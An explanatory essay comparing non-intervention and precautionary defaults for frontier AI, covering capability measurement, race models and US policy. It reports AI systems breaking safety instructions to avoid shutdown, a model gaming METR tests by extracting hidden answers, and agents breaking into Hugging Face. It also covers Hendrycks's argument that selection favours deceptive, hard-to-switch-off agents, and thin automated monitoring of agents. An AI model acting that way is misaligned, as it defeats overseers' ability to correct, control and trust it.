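# Non-Intervention and Precaution as Starting Rules for AI Development

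## Starting rules for a technology whose risks are unknown

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems able to learn from data and to produce text, images, predictions, decisions or actions. Most of the current debate about its dangers concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program and analyse, and increasingly carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. Capability means what a system can do, as distinct from what its makers permit or what it is inclined to do.

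Nobody knows how dangerous the next frontier models will be. The main fears are these:

- misuse, in which criminals or untrained amateurs get from AI the skill to mount frauds, cyberattacks or biological attacks;
- loss of control, in which autonomous systems act against instructions and people have no reliable way to stop them;
- economic disruption, in which AI displaces workers and shifts income from labour to the owners of capital;
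- concentration of power, in which a few companies or governments hold abilities that put them beyond democratic control.

Some of these risks have already appeared on a small scale. The United Nations panel notes that criminals have used AI in cyberattacks, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Developers are training the next models without knowing how much worse these problems could get.

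### Who may act, and who must prove what

A starting rule, or default, is the rule that applies to a technology while evidence about its risks is inadequate. Every society has one, whether or not anybody chose it. If the legislature has passed no law on training bigger AI models, for example, a company may train one next month, so the legislature permits the training by doing nothing.

Criminal courts have the same problem. A judge cannot partly convict a defendant while waiting for better evidence, so the presumption of innocence settles doubtful cases. The prosecution bears the burden of proof, which means it must supply the evidence, and whoever bears that burden loses when evidence is lacking.

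There are two pure starting rules for AI. Non-intervention lets development proceed with no AI-specific limits until someone shows harm, while a purely cautious rule makes development wait until someone shows that it is acceptably safe. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), an essay in favour of letting innovation proceed, compares them to green and red traffic lights. It links the green light to permissionless innovation, which lets people try new technologies without prior approval, and the red light to the precautionary principle, under which a serious threat can justify protection before science has established the harm.

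Under non-intervention, the burden of proof falls on critics, regulators and victims rather than the developer. With AI, they often cannot see the evidence. In 2026 four researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside the developer Anthropic to find out how much its own models were speeding up its research. METR published its report on 5 November, but Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outside groups like METR get access only as far as company policy allows. A purely precautionary rule would put the burden on the developer, which has the data. But the developer would then have to prove something close to a negative, which may be impossible for a general-purpose system.

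Few people defend pure non-intervention or pure precaution for every use of AI. Technology Liberation Front accepts strict precaution where harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life, and counts autonomous weapons as such a case. Governments also have many options between the two rules. They can rely on general law, such as negligence suits, product recalls and consumer protection. They can let developers proceed but require them to report what they are building and their test results. They can require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set capability threshold, or require a licence for each model. Each step towards licensing moves some of the burden of proof from the public to the developer.

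### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The Technology Liberation Front essay also requires critics to prove their case with risk analysis that weighs costs against benefits. This assumes that someone can quantify the danger, which is often impossible.

Since Frank Knight in the 1920s, economists have distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as when a gambler works out the odds of a roulette bet. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but not the probabilities. Someone who lends money to a friend opening a restaurant knows it could succeed or fail but has no reliable odds for this friend's restaurant. Under ignorance, people do not even know the possible outcomes. Someone buying hairspray in 1960 could not have weighed the danger to the ozone layer, because nobody had yet thought of it.

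AI-assisted fraud will move towards the category of risk as cases accumulate and insurers count them. Loss of control belongs under uncertainty because people can describe it, but informed people disagree wildly about the odds. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of mass death or the overthrow of a government within six months. Mother Jones treats that timescale as an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes. Harms that nobody has yet imagined belong under ignorance.

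Technology Liberation Front uses this last category to argue against rules set in advance. Such rules can be over-inclusive, restraining people because of problems that never develop, and under-inclusive, missing harms that nobody foresaw. The point about under-inclusion is sound, but it supports non-intervention less than it seems to, because neither starting rule catches an unforeseen harm at first. The two rules differ in how widely they let the technology spread before someone notices the harm.

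### The two errors

A society deciding without good evidence can err by restricting something safe or by permitting something dangerous. Changing the default alone cannot make both errors less likely.

| Starting rule | If the technology is in fact safe | If the technology is in fact dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed until someone shows harm | No error: the benefits come early | Error: people suffer the harm before anyone has proved it |
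| Wait until someone shows safety | Error: people go without the benefits, perhaps for years | No error: the harm does not happen |

The choice between permitting and restricting a technology depends on the expected loss from each. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is dangerous, *H* the harm from permitting it if it is dangerous, and *B* the benefit lost by restricting it if it is safe. Permitting it has the lower expected loss when *p* × *H* is less than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *B*, permitting the technology is the better choice when the chance of danger is below 10 per cent. If *H* is 999 times *B*, that threshold falls to 0.1 per cent.

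Where people face risk in the strict sense, they can do this sum and hardly need a starting rule. Under uncertainty, they don't know *p*. An official who guesses 0.01 per cent and another who guesses 5 per cent will reach opposite answers from the same file, so the starting rule decides the outcome. Under ignorance, they don't know *H* either. The sum also treats the decision as final, but in practice people learn from using a technology and can learn from studying it while they wait.

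### How developers make and use a frontier model

A starting rule for AI has to attach to something, and the making of a frontier model offers several places.

Developers begin by collecting enormous quantities of text, images and code, and by building or renting data centres full of specialised chips. The United Nations panel estimates that 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China. Installations this large are hard to hide, so before a model exists, a government could require reports of big chip purchases or cap the computing power used to train it.

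Pre-training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the data well. Engineers do not write its abilities in by hand, so they find out much of what it can do by testing it afterwards, which is one reason evidence comes late. A rule could require notice before any training run above a certain size, or tests at intervals during the run.

Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rewards success, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. The method has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and works less well where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning also helps turn a text predictor into an agent, a system that plans and acts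 towards a goal with tools such as a web browser. A rule at this stage could govern which tasks developers use for training and how well they isolate the agents from the internet.

The finished model is then used inside the company, often to build its successor. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR's Anthropic report identified three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026, and staff with access to the most capable one estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That estimate comes from chat polls and interviews, so it is weak as a measurement, but it does show heavy use before any release. By the company's own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. A rule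 that applies only at release would not cover any of this use, and it would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI agents carried out during a test in July 2026.

A developer releases a model by opening it to customers through an app or a programming interface, or by publishing the model's internal numbers for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall it. Release is the most familiar point for a prior rule, which sets conditions before an activity begins, such as mandatory testing by outsiders. Some outside testing already happens by agreement. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. Once the model is in use, after-the-fact rules such as liability for damage apply.

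### How fast capabilities change

The time available to collect evidence depends on how fast the models improve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of this, METR's time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the horizon, the curve has the form

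P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of a task, and as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns, it does not measure how long an AI system can work unattended. Nor does the model succeed half the time on every task near its horizon. GPT-5 always solved about a third of such tasks, always failed another third, and was erratic on the rest.

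| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | on METR's chart from May 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the first four values, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) gives the last. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every four and a half to five months. The 2025 paper had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. The older estimates look fairly reliable, because when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the new values generally fell within the old margins of error.

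When METR published its entry for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has even odds of completing. This requires tasks the model solves and harder ones it fails, but the best models had begun to solve some of the hardest tasks available. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set has few very long tasks and that the human times for these are more often guesses. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cheating made the estimates even less reliable. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup, and in one task it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected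 answer. METR found that the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how it treated those runs.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents measurements that METR released on 20 November 2026, which include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information for both figures, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

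Critics doubt that such numbers describe real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that the tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, and that mistakes seldom have consequences. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal company data showing that models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times longer. METR had expected a gap of at most tenfold, because its human testers lack the background that a company's own staff bring to each task.

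The critics have the stronger argument about the level of capability. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a human two to four hours. That would put the horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, at two or three hours, far short of a week. But the rate was 23 per cent in March, so success on messy real tasks also doubled in seven months, which is fast compared with the pace at which outsiders gather evidence. The United Nations panel calls the result an "evidence dilemma", because by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act on it. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 60 per cent in that time.

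## What drives AI development when nobody intervenes

People who want governments to leave AI alone sometimes say that it should evolve naturally. They may mean that the technology itself determines how it develops, which would make intervention futile. They may mean that nobody plans its development, and that unplanned processes, such as markets, often do better than planned ones. Or they may mean that AI should stay unregulated, which assumes that it is unregulated now.

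### Whether the technology fixes its own path

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to the result. Its best evidence is simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so the world would probably have had telephones at about that time without Bell. Similarly, Google and Anthropic had chatbots of their own within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

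In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to argue that society shapes technology. The most common bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel and could pitch its rider over the handlebars. Athletic young men liked the speed and danger, while many women and older men wanted a safer one, so no single design was best for everyone. Makers offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders who used it began to win. Low-wheeled bicycles with air tyres then suited both groups and became the standard design.

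The political theorist Langdon Winner accepted part of each view. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) he argued that people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology and much less once they have invested in it. He also argued that a few technologies, such as the atomic bomb, practically require central control no matter who builds them. He later complained that studies like Pinch and Bijker's leave out the groups who had no say in a design.

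The economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how a market can lock in to one technology even when buyers' tastes differ. In his model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them. Suppose a buyer who prefers A values it at 10 and B at 6, plus 1 for each earlier adopter of that technology. She buys A unless B is more than four adopters ahead. Buyers who prefer B have the opposite values. While the lead is four or less, all buyers follow their own taste and the lead changes randomly. Eventually it passes four, and every later buyer chooses the leader. One technology is certain to take the market, but nobody can predict beforehand which one, and it may be the worse one in the long run. It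 is less clear how often the worse technology wins in practice, and economists still dispute the most famous supposed case, the QWERTY keyboard.

Chips, software and trained engineers now all suit neural networks, which makes each new neural network cheaper to build than a rival kind of AI. This looks like lock-in, although neural networks also won because they worked better. Determinists are probably right that somebody would have built large language models once computing became cheap enough. But that doesn't mean the technology determines how developers train those models, what tests they run, or when they release them, and a starting rule would govern those decisions.

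### What nobody plans, and what developers choose

AI models have some abilities that nobody planned. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that language models picked up basic arithmetic and coding from internet text without anyone teaching them. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had also got it to explain how to build a bomb. Its makers had tried to prevent such answers but had not foreseen how people would get round the restrictions.

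Yet developers choose the training data, the behaviour they reward, the size of the model, the release date and how to divide their computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier company's accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. Anthropic describes its own computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, products or internal use. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic gave safety work about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment, the problem of making AI behave as its developers and users intend. If capabilities grow faster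 than safety knowledge, these budgets are part of the reason.

Nobody, however, chooses the pace of the industry as a whole. Each company sets its own, with an eye on the others.

### The rules and money already at work

AI is not free of regulation now. Governments already push its development in several directions:

- Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the details several times.
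- The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $39 billion to subsidise chip factories.
- Copyright law affects what developers can train on. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.
- Negligence and product liability law can make a developer pay for damage, even where no law mentions AI.
- California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act ask frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, as Anthropic (2026) notes in announcing a revision of its own safety policy.

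Financial incentives influence AI development more than most of these rules do. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Much of it pays for data centres, which earn nothing while idle. Anthropic was preparing in November for what could be the biggest share offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

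A government that declines to pass AI-specific limits leaves in place a mixture of subsidies, trade restrictions, court rulings and investors' expectations, which nobody designed to produce safe AI.

### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, thinks such an environment will favour AI systems with undesirable traits. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions do not require genes. Companies already run many different AI agents, new models reuse the designs and data of old ones, and developers copy what sells.

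Hendrycks then asks which traits would spread. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will tend to earn more for its owner. An agent that is difficult to switch off will stay in use longer. During training, human raters reward answers they believe to be true, so a model can get more reward by telling them what they already think. Hendrycks calls these traits selfish because they help the system spread in ways that harm people. A system can have them without any selfish intention, as a cuckoo does when it lays eggs in another bird's nest.

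I think Hendrycks's three conditions are not enough to support his argument here, because people do the selecting. Breeders produced sheepdogs by keeping the puppies that behaved well, and a developer can likewise throw out a model that lies and train another.

 They establish that selection will happen, but the traits it favours depend on what developers and customers reward. Many customers will pay for reliability.

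Breeders can only select for what they notice, though. They chose bulldogs for their flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, developers who reward high test scores can get models that cheat on tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR evaluated it. Customers mostly notice harm to themselves, so a firm will drop an agent that deletes its files but may keep one that defrauds strangers. Hendrycks adds that even if some developers select carefully, less careful ones will outcompete them. Whether he is right depends on how much developers gain by moving faster.

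### A model of racing developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how much safety competing AI teams would give up to finish first.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

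A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at complete safety, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent, a gain worth 0.01 to it. It also takes on a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so it cuts, and so does its rival. As safety falls, winning becomes worth less, because the winner may cause a disaster. Both teams stop cutting at *s* = 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a further cut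 are both 0.005.

The probability of disaster is then 50 per cent. Each team still wins half the time, exactly as it would have if both had stayed at complete safety, but its expected payoff has halved from 0.5 to 0.25. In general, teams without information choose

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. It chooses *s* = lead ÷ *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. With capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If it took more precautions, the other team could overtake it by taking almost none. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities:

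| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and so does making skill matter more. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and they seldom win against many rivals. Information about capabilities increases the danger because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks.

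These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race and one winner, while real companies release models every few months and can learn from each other's accidents. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger its shortcuts create. The only information it considers is about who is ahead, so it gives no reason to keep safety test results secret. The basic mechanism is more believable than the numbers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the limitations of its 737 Max, which led to deaths.

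### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

The clearest evidence from AI itself comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules first published in September 2023 that required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain levels of capability. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

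One reason Anthropic gave was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for later models. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

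Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement that Firstpost reports.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if its safeguards don't yet match those of its relevant competitors and it has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument. The first promise closely resembles the race model, in which the leader can take only as many safety precautions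 as its lead allows.

thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider the change a broken commitment. The change is limited evidence that competition overrides caution. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. It also reported that it had introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face. So companies do take precautions under competition when the cost is reasonable or an accident has just embarrassed them, but Anthropic would not keep an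 open-ended promise to stop alone.

### How far AI speeds up AI research

Competition could matter more if AI systems increasingly build more capable AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. This would also weaken the comparison with breeders, since people would do less of the selecting.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The scale Anthropic used, from the research group Epoch AI, runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes close collaboration, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the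 figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings.

Supervision can be thin even below AL5. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. One automated system checked their actions beforehand, and another flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Around 50 of those went to a person.

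The share of work AI does doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, because the remaining work limits the overall speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this effect at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmark scores also may not reflect real automation, and propose tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

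METR's November report on Anthropic found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmarks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the true acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times and attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI, also with great uncertainty. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the acceleration. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic's redactions make these doubts hard for outsiders to settle. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the evidence could give others a roadmap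 for going faster.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training chips. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

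Efficiency affects later research in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or, more often, harder to find. Greater efficiency also produces more capable models, which help researchers make further discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The acceleration sustains itself when

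direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.4 and the product in brackets is 0.3. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency then speeds up discovery by 0.7 per cent. Because discovery speeds up by less than efficiency rises, the growth rate of efficiency gradually falls. If better models raised the product to 0.7, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would rise. Shortages of human judgment, data or computing power for experiments could lower the growth rate again.

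Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to compare this condition with data. The condition is met only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising. The estimate is rough, partly because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

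METR's later finding does not contradict this. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while its supply of computing power was still growing, so the finding cannot show what would happen if that supply stopped growing. It does make it more likely that the figure has moved closer to 15 per cent. METR also saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion.

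The pace of AI still depends on people who supply chips, staff and money, and they could slow it by supplying less. If the feedback from AI progress became self-sustaining, progress could accelerate even if they held those supplies constant.

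## The case for innovation without prior approval

Supporters of non-intervention think deliberately slowing AI, or making developers ask permission first, would usually do more harm than good. They developed most of their argument before today's AI models existed, in disputes over biotechnology, drones and the internet.

### What the doctrine's authors propose

Policy analyst Adam Thierer, who wrote the Technology Liberation Front essay, popularised the term "permissionless innovation" in a 2014 book. He would have the courts and consumer protection agencies deal with any harm from new technologies, and denies that this is anarchy.

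His exception for grave harm is hard to apply to frontier AI. He joins its conditions with "or", so a catastrophic harm could qualify even if it were unlikely. But he also demands a cost-benefit analysis, which critics cannot supply while nobody knows the odds. Besides autonomous weapons, he thinks some police profiling software may qualify, but not the vast majority of AI.

The philosopher Max More developed the proactionary principle after a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, which he had co-founded to promote the use of technology to overcome human limits. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. It allows restrictions only where the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and it gives proven threats priority over hypothetical ones. It also requires decision makers to count lost opportunities as fully as direct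 harm and to set a date to reconsider their decisions. In 2006 More suggested industry standards, self-regulation and public report cards as alternatives to restriction.

The innovation principle is a related but milder position. Thierer quotes a version from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which holds that most innovations are beneficial and carry little risk, so governments should encourage them. In 2013 the heads of 12 large companies asked the European Union to adopt a narrower version, under which legislators would take into account the effect on innovation whenever they consider a precautionary law. A government could follow this narrower version and still require prior approval.

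### The doctrine in US federal policy

The US government has adopted much of this thinking for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so President Trump acted on his own, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he argues that US companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win a race with the country's adversaries.

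An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funds from states whose AI laws it judged onerous. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws, except in areas such as child safety. The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and on 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework that used the same phrase, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

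Thierer and More base their case mainly on what people learn by experimenting. The race with China is a separate argument for speed, and it would hold even if the experiments taught nobody anything.

In September 2026, after the AI industry itself warned about the dangers of frontier models, Trump called the issue a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has enormous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

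Later that month the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. The vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In October Trump formed a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). On 3 December members of his AI task force met six signatories. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The administration therefore accepts some precautions, provided the companies agree to them.

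The November elections have not changed this policy so far. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities fall short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto. Jones Walker notes in *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) that the executive order and its litigation task force both survive the election. On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed international rules that would stifle AI, although he conceded that AI had some bad elements, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

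The election weakened the campaign to override state laws. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) considers Congress far less likely to override them now. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, would have barred states from adding certain safety duties of their own. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that lets stricter state laws stand, but her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to it. Some supporters of light regulation also see an opportunity. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that the threat of a veto could produce a modest law that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

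### Unforeseen benefits

The argument behind the doctrine has five premises:

1. Nobody can foresee a technology's largest benefits.
2. People learn more from trial and error than regulators can know beforehand.
3. Prior approval is expensive and protects established companies from new ones.
4. Delay costs lives and income.
5. People can correct harms after they appear.

If the first premise is true, a rule that discourages a thousand small projects will also stop some great successes. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) looks for this effect after the European Union's GDPR, which restricts what companies may do with personal data, came into force in May 2018. The study tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store, quarter by quarter, from July 2016 to October 2019.

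Comparing the fall in new apps with the fall in successful ones shows how well developers can predict success. Suppose a law halves the number of new apps. If developers could predict success perfectly, they would abandon only the apps that few people would have used, and total use of new apps would hardly fall. If success were pure luck, half of the future hits would disappear too, and use would also halve. After the GDPR, the number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent, and the number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so success was close to unpredictable.

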